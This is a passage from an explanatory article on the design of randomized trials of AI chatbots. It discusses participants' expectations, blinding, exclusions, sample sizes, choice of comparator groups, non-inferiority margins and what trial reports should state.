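If chatbot users expect larger gains than search users, comparing only people with the same expectations doesn't solve the problem. A chatbot user who expects to gain just 5 points may be unusually skeptical, while a search user who expects the same gain may be typical. The two may also differ in skill, experience or willingness to use their tool. Random assignment makes the full groups comparable, but it doesn't ensure that subsets chosen by expectation are.

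Asking participants again during the task shows whether their beliefs about the tool change, as they did in the Active Site laboratory trial. But later answers also reflect how well people are doing. In the biology study by Zhang and colleagues, participants with LLMs were more confident than the control group at every time step, but they were also more accurate, so they may have been confident because they were succeeding. That study also measured confidence in answers, which isn't the same as belief in a tool. Both groups were overconfident. When LLM users said they were 100% confident, their accuracy averaged about 45%, compared with 35% for the control group.

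Asking participants about their expectations only at the end of the trial makes this problem worse. Suppose both groups initially expect a 10-point gain, but the chatbot is much more useful. Chatbot users may later remember being more hopeful than they were, and researchers would then blame expectation for a difference that the tool caused. Researchers could also miss a real difference in expectations. If the chatbot group starts with high hopes and the tool disappoints them, the groups may give similar answers at the end even though their expectations differed for most of the trial.

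In *Action video game play facilitates “learning to learn”*, a later study of game training, researchers asked participants about their expectations after the training in the first experiment. In the replication, they asked after introducing participants to their game but before the training began.

Asking people early how much a tool will help may suggest to them that it should. Researchers can ask a random half of each group and check whether that half performs differently. They can also survey a separate sample, as Boot and colleagues did, but Stothart and colleagues point out that their respondents had read about only one exercise program. People in a real trial may know what the other group is getting and so expect less from their own activity. This is likely in an AI trial whose consent form mentions a chatbot.

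### Asking people which tool they have

Asking participants to guess their group is useful only if they could guess wrong. People using a search engine know it isn't a chatbot, but those using an older model may not know which model it is. The table gives three hypothetical results for a trial in which equal-sized groups use a newer or an older model.

| Situation | Newer-model group guessing "newer" | Older-model group guessing "newer" | Correct guesses overall |
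|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Nobody can tell, but most are hopeful | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Many can tell | 80% | 20% | 80% |

In the second row, most people in the older-model group are wrong, but the comparison is still fair because both groups believe the same thing. In the third, the groups believe different things. If people who can't tell guess at random, 60% must have known which model they had, since half of the other 40% would also guess correctly. Researchers should report the guesses for each group, because the overall share of correct guesses is the same in the first two rows.

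People who finish a good report may conclude that they had the newer model, so a correct guess doesn't always mean that blinding failed early enough to affect the result. Asking participants to guess after the first few messages, and to explain their guess, helps separate those who recognized the model from those who inferred it from their own success.

### Checking effort and novelty

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends giving both groups the same interface, with the AI features switched off for the control group. It also advises researchers to record active and idle time, the number of AI queries, revisions, and keyboard and mouse activity. Researchers can use these records to check whether one group rushed or barely used its tool.

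Completion times and interaction counts are limited evidence that two groups tried equally hard. A chatbot user may finish early because the chatbot wrote a good draft or because the user stopped caring, and one long request to a chatbot can replace several searches. Researchers can ask people how hard they worked, as Hong and colleagues did, but people judge effort by their own standards, so similar ratings can reflect different amounts of effort.

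Novelty is easier to study in a trial with several sessions, because researchers can see whether the gain shrinks as people get used to the tool. But people also become more skilled with practice, which can hide the decline. Suppose novelty adds 6 points in the first session and nothing in the last, while skill adds nothing in the first and 6 points in the last. The gain would be the same in both sessions, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that novelty had no effect. Letting everyone practice with the chatbot before assignment reduces both changes, though it may make the control group more aware of what it is missing.

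Dropout can reveal a difference in motivation that doesn't show up in the other records. In the eight-day nutrition study described earlier, more people dropped out of the ChatGPT group than the Google group. In the laboratory trial, 13 of 77 people in the LLM group and 12 of 76 in the internet-only group did not meet the attendance requirement. These similar numbers are reassuring, but different kinds of people may have left each group.

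### Excluding people who never used their tool

Excluding participants who never opened their assigned tool can undo the balance that randomization created, even though those participants can't have benefited from the tool. People decide whether to open a tool after assignment, and their decision may depend on which tool they were given.

Suppose each group has 20 unmotivated people who score 40, 60 typical people who score 70, and 20 experts who score 90, and neither tool affects scores. Both groups average 68. In the chatbot group, the unmotivated people never open the chatbot. In the search group, the experts never use the search engine because they already know the answers. Excluding the non-users raises the chatbot group's average to 75 and lowers the search group's to 62.5. The chatbot then appears to add 12.5 points, even though it had no effect and each group lost 20 people.

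Excluding people can change a trial's apparent conclusion even when the groups stay the same size. The LLM group's advantage in cell culture became significant only when Hong and colleagues left out people with poor attendance, which lowered the p-value from 0.059 to 0.025. Few of the excluded people succeeded in either group (2 of 13 with LLMs and 2 of 12 without), so the exclusion shows no obvious sign of bias. But people may have stopped attending because of how their work was going, so the result that includes everyone is more trustworthy.

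The exclusions in the forecasting trial were easier to defend, as explained earlier. Schoenegger and colleagues excluded 161 of 1,152 people, including some who failed an attention check. If people left before noticing any difference between the assistants, the exclusion rates should be similar across groups. Reporting the number excluded from each group would let readers check this.

The guidelines recommend analyzing everyone in their assigned group and then, as a secondary check, estimating the effect on people who used the tool. Researchers can also ask everyone to open a chatbot and send a test message before assignment. Excluding anyone who refuses at that stage won't unbalance the groups, though the results will then apply only to people willing to try a chatbot.

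### Whether expectation belongs in the result

For Paskov and colleagues, the central choice in interpreting trials where people know they have AI is whether to remove the effects of expectation or include them.

A researcher judging a model has good reason to treat participants' expectations as a source of bias. If enthusiasm adds 3 points to a famous model's score and nothing to an obscure one's, the famous model may score higher without giving better advice. Expectations also vary with how researchers describe the AI and whom they recruit, which makes results from different trials harder to compare.

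An employer deciding whether to introduce a chatbot has good reason to include the effect of staff expectations in the estimate. Staff will know that they have the chatbot, so a trial that removes their enthusiasm or distrust measures it under conditions that the employer will not have. If confidence in the tool leads people to attempt harder work and they do it well, the company benefits.

In the University of Illinois News Bureau's article, Simons responds to arguments like this by saying that placebo effects can be helpful, but people still need to know what causes an improvement. He would not want schools to change what they teach, or older people to buy brain-training games, if the benefit comes only from expecting to improve. The same objection applies to an expensive chatbot if users would have as much confidence in a cheaper one. Ordinary staff may also be less enthusiastic than people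 who volunteered for a trial.

Even an employer who wants to include enthusiasm in the measured effect should not include the control group's disappointment. Suppose the chatbot group scores 12 points higher than the search group, with 8 points due to better answers, 2 to enthusiasm and 2 to disappointment. A researcher judging the model wants the 8-point effect. The employer wants the 10-point effect, because its staff are using search as usual and have not just lost a chance at something better. The trial's 12-point result overstates both effects. Promising the control group access to the chatbot afterward, which the guidelines recommend on ethical grounds, might reduce the disappointment.

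A test of misuse risk should count the effect of expectation to the extent that a real attacker would share that expectation. An attacker who trusts a chatbot may persist for longer, which is part of the danger. But trials give all participants the same task and usually pay them to attempt it, so the results can't show whether believing in AI help would lead someone to try in the first place.

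## Choosing the groups and the sample size

A trial costs more when the comparator is useful, because the gap between the groups is then small and researchers need many more participants to distinguish it from chance.

### What a strong comparator costs

Researchers usually plan for 80% power and count a result as significant at the 5% level. With two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is about:

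16 / d²

Here d is the true difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded, where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power.

Suppose scores in the invented report-writing trial have a standard deviation of 24 points. The table shows how many people a trial of the new chatbot would need.

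| Comparator | Difference | d | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22 points | 0.92 | 19 |
| Sham AI | 18 points | 0.75 | 28 |
| Search engine | 12 points | 0.50 | 64 |
| Older chatbot | 6 points | 0.25 | 256 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes a sample four times as large. The FDA guideline gives the same warning about drug trials, since two working drugs differ less from each other than either does from a placebo.

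The median study in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues had 110 participants, or 55 per group if the groups were equal. In the example, a trial of that size would have about a 74% chance of detecting the gain over search, but a 26% chance for the gain over the older chatbot. It would also exaggerate any gain over the older chatbot that it did detect, because the true gap is 6 points and only an observed gap of about 9 points or more would be significant.

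*Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) had somewhat larger groups. Its participants chose a live event using search filters (104 people), an AI chat (156) or both (102), so the experiment tested AI chat both as a replacement for filters and as an addition to them. By the same arithmetic, it could reliably detect differences of about 0.35 to 0.4 standard deviations between the filter group and the others. Detecting a difference of 0.25 would take about two and a half times as many people in the smaller groups.

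*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, by Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, recommends a stricter threshold of 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects, because false positives can mislead a young field. This raises the 16 in the formula to about 27. Researchers without earlier results should plan for a d of 0.3 to 0.4, which requires roughly 170 to 300 people per group. Those effect sizes may be reasonable for a comparison with search but too optimistic for one with last year's model. At a d of 0.25, the stricter threshold requires about 430 people per group.

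### Getting by with fewer people

Researchers can reduce these numbers by giving everyone a similar task before assignment and adjusting the results for those first scores. If r is the correlation between people's first and later scores, the required sample size is multiplied by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.7, the comparison with the older chatbot would need about 130 people per group instead of 256. Kelly and colleagues recommend this adjustment and suggest that researchers may also use the first scores to balance the groups when assigning people.

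Another option is a crossover trial, in which each person works under more than one condition, as the doctors did in the study by Wu and colleagues. If people's scores under the two conditions have a correlation of 0.5, a crossover trial of the new chatbot against the older one needs about 128 people in total, compared with 512 in a trial with separate groups.

A crossover would reduce the number of participants needed most when comparing two chatbots, but it can also damage that comparison most, because people who use both may learn which is which. Having participants do a first task before they are assigned to a group avoids this problem.

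### When both groups score the same

Suppose the search group and the chatbot group both average 60. Without a third group, researchers can't tell which of these situations they are in:

| No tool | Search | Chatbot | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | 60 | Both tools help about equally |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | Neither tool helps, or the trial couldn't detect help |
| 65 | 60 | 60 | Both tools make people worse |

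Assay sensitivity is a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. Finding a clear difference demonstrates this ability, but a trial that finds no difference may have lacked it. The FDA guideline lists common reasons why drug trials lack assay sensitivity, and most have counterparts in AI trials. Participants may barely use their assigned tool, the control group may use other chatbots, or the task may be so easy that people do well without help.

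If one of the tools clearly beats a third group with no tool, the trial was able to detect a benefit. The third group can be small, because its gap with the others should be large. In a trial with 256 people using each chatbot, about 19 people with no tool would be enough to detect the older chatbot's 16-point advantage over no tool, adding less than 4% to the sample. But detecting a 16-point gap doesn't prove that the trial would have detected a 6-point one, so researchers still need to check the width of the confidence interval.

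A trial with three groups can't show whether using a chatbot is better than not using one if all three groups have a chatbot. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial offered to 5,960 US adults through Google's health app. It compared two versions of an agent designed to prepare people for a doctor's appointment with a chatbot given minimal instructions. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive than the ordinary chatbot's and similarly safe.

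The first result shows that the clinicians could tell which conversations were more comprehensive, but not that they would have noticed a difference in safety, particularly if nearly every conversation scored close to the maximum. Because everyone had a chatbot, the trial can't show whether the ordinary chatbot prepared people any better than writing their own list of questions.

Trials of misuse risk need a different third group. According to the FDA guideline, a trial meant to show that a drug doesn't cause a side effect should ordinarily include a drug that does. A developer that hopes to find no uplift could also give one group help that should work, such as lessons from an experienced technician on a harmless laboratory task. If even that group does no better than the internet-only group, the task or the time limit may be hiding the benefit of any help, including the chatbot's. Such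 a group would have made the Active Site laboratory trial easier to interpret, but it would not have fixed the trial's low power.

### Claiming that a tool is no worse than search

Even if a trial with 64 people per group found identical averages for search and the chatbot, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 8 points worse with the chatbot to 8 points better.

Researchers need a non-inferiority comparison, like the one Alyakin and colleagues attempted in neurosurgery, to claim that the chatbot is no worse than search. Before the trial, researchers choose the largest loss they would accept, called the margin. With a margin of 3 points, a confidence interval from −2 to 2 passes and one from −5 to 6 fails, even though neither shows a significant difference. An equivalence comparison sets a limit on both sides, so the interval must also exclude a gain of 3 points or more.

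Small margins require large samples. If the two tools are truly equal, the sample-size formula still works with the margin in place of the expected difference. A margin of three points is 0.125 standard deviations, so each group needs 1,024 people.

The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) explains how to choose the margin, which is limited by how much loss users can accept and by how much the comparator itself helps. If earlier trials estimated the gain from search over nothing at between 6 and 14 points, a chatbot 6 points worse than search might not help at all, so the margin must be smaller than 6. A margin of 3 would preserve at least half of search's smallest plausible benefit, provided that search still helps as much as it did in those trials.

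The European Medicines Agency says researchers should admit that they can't show non-inferiority rather than choose whatever margin their budget allows. It also rejects a looser margin based on advantages that the new treatment might have. If a chatbot is supposed to be faster than search, for example, the trial should test its speed as a separate outcome.

"No worse than search" is the right claim when people already know that search helps with the task and the chatbot has some other advantage, such as lower cost or better privacy. A company that would pay extra for better reports needs evidence that the chatbot beats search.

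Contamination makes the groups' scores more alike, which makes it harder to show that a new tool is better in an ordinary trial but makes success more likely in a non-inferiority trial. Researchers therefore have a strong reason to prevent it only in the ordinary trial. A developer that says its new model is no more dangerous than the last one is also making a non-inferiority claim, and would benefit from contamination in the same way. The margin in that claim is the increase in risk the developer considers acceptable.

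### A trial for a company considering an upgrade

Suppose a company's writers already have last year's chatbot, and the vendor offers a new one at a higher price. The company could upgrade, keep the old chatbot or cancel its subscription. It randomly assigns its writers to three groups, all of which keep their usual word processor, templates and web search. The first group gets nothing else, the second also gets the old chatbot, and the third also gets the new one. Suppose their average scores are 60, 69 and 75, respectively.

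| Comparison | Difference | What the company learns |
|---|---|---|
| New model and old model | 6 points | Whether the upgrade is worth the extra price |
| Old model and usual tools | 9 points | Whether the current subscription is worth keeping |
| New model and usual tools | 15 points | What the new model would be worth if the vendor retired the old one |

With the same standard deviation of 24, the company needs 256 people using each model but only about 72 using the usual tools, or 584 in total. Adjusting for a report that everyone writes before assignment could cut the total to about 300. The company should state in advance that the effect of the upgrade is its main question, because testing three differences and emphasizing the best one makes a false positive more likely.

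If the two models tie, the company can compare them with the third group to decide what to do next. If the third group scores 60 and both model groups score 69, that suggests keeping the old model. If all three groups score 60, the result gives no reason to pay for either model, although the company should first check that people used the models and that the task left room for improvement.

The company tells everyone that some writers will have an AI assistant and others won't, and that chance decides who does. It also says that after the trial it will reveal which model each person had. All of this is true, so the trial avoids the deception that the balanced placebo design requires. Both models appear in the same window under the name "Assistant", with the same instructions. Writers who have used the old model for a year may still recognize it, so the company should ask them early on which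 one they think they have.

The group with the usual tools also needs a clear rule about personal chatbots. The best rule is the one the company would enforce if it canceled the subscription. If the company would let staff use free chatbots, blocking free chatbots during the trial would make the subscription look more valuable than it is.

### What recent guidance says about comparators

Two publications from 2026 offer general advice. Kelly and colleagues adapted their 33 guidelines from medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering, and say that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research. Several deal with comparators:

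- Say whether the control group has no tool, a placebo interface, an alternative tool or standard practice, and justify the choice.
- Don't give the AI group extra training or a better interface as well.
- Name the comparison in the title, and say in the abstract whether the aim is to show superiority, non-inferiority or equivalence, or just to explore.
- Report separately whether participants, staff, graders and analysts were blinded, and say so if blinding was impossible.

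Paskov and colleagues interviewed researchers, who proposed that trial reports name the technology or way of working that the AI would displace. The interviewees also suggested standard sets of tools for control groups in common settings, such as academic research or professional services, so that readers could compare trials more easily. Paskov and colleagues did not endorse any particular proposal. The choice of comparator should fit the decision that the result will inform.

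Both publications recommend that researchers state the comparator, keep the model version fixed and monitor AI use in the control group. They differ on how similar the two conditions should be. Kelly and colleagues want everything except the AI to be identical, including the interface. The interviewees' advice suggests giving the control group whatever people would use without the AI, which might be Google in an ordinary browser. The first approach is better for isolating the effect of the AI, and the second for deciding whether to adopt it. Kelly and colleagues also allow an alternative tool as a control, but don't explain how to reconcile this with keeping the interface identical.

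The advice also has gaps. None of the 33 guidelines recommends a third group to establish assay sensitivity, and the suggested effect size of 0.3 to 0.4 is the same for a weak comparator as for a strong one. Neither publication specifies how old an older model used as the control should be. The interviewees proposed standard sets of tools, but Paskov and colleagues don't define one, so researchers still have to decide whether "internet access" includes AI summaries.

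### What a report must state

*Empowering Clinical Trial Design through AI* (2025) tested PowerGPT, an AI tool for choosing statistical tests and calculating sample sizes, with 36 participants. The control group could use textbooks, statistical software and search engines such as Google, but no AI. The PowerGPT group received brief training and could use only PowerGPT.

Because the report lists these tools, readers can check its conclusions. Nobody in the control group had an ordinary chatbot, so the design doesn't isolate the benefit of PowerGPT from that of AI assistance in general, although the report says it does. The difference between the groups could also include the effect of the training. A group that may use Google but not AI also needs instructions for handling Google's AI summaries.

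The table lists the minimum that a report should say about each group, with examples from the company's trial.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version | Exact name and date of both models, their hidden instructions and safety filters, and any updates during the trial |
| Permitted tools | Word processor, company templates, and web search with AI summaries visible |
| Blocked tools | The company's chatbot for the group with usual tools, and how the company blocked it |
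| Instructions | What each group heard about its tools, the time limit, any training and the other groups |
| Actual use | Share of people in each group who used the assigned model, another chatbot or neither |

Model versions are hard to keep fixed. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing more requests while the team was still planning its study, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches everyone in the AI group at once, the comparison with the control group can remain fair, but the result describes a product that changed during the trial. In a trial comparing two models, an update to only one could change the difference between the groups partway through.

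McCaslin and colleagues ask that reports on dangerous capabilities give the exact model version and the safeguards that were active. They also ask developers to say which results would have led them to the opposite conclusion, and whether they decided this in advance. This information is especially useful when a trial finds no difference, because almost any small trial can fail to find one.

Safety reports often leave out much of this. One interviewee complained to Paskov and colleagues that it is hard to tell from developers' reports whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice test or did an intensive planning exercise. Developers have good reason to withhold details of a dangerous task, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest showing those details to an independent body instead. But that reason rarely applies to whether the control group could use Google.
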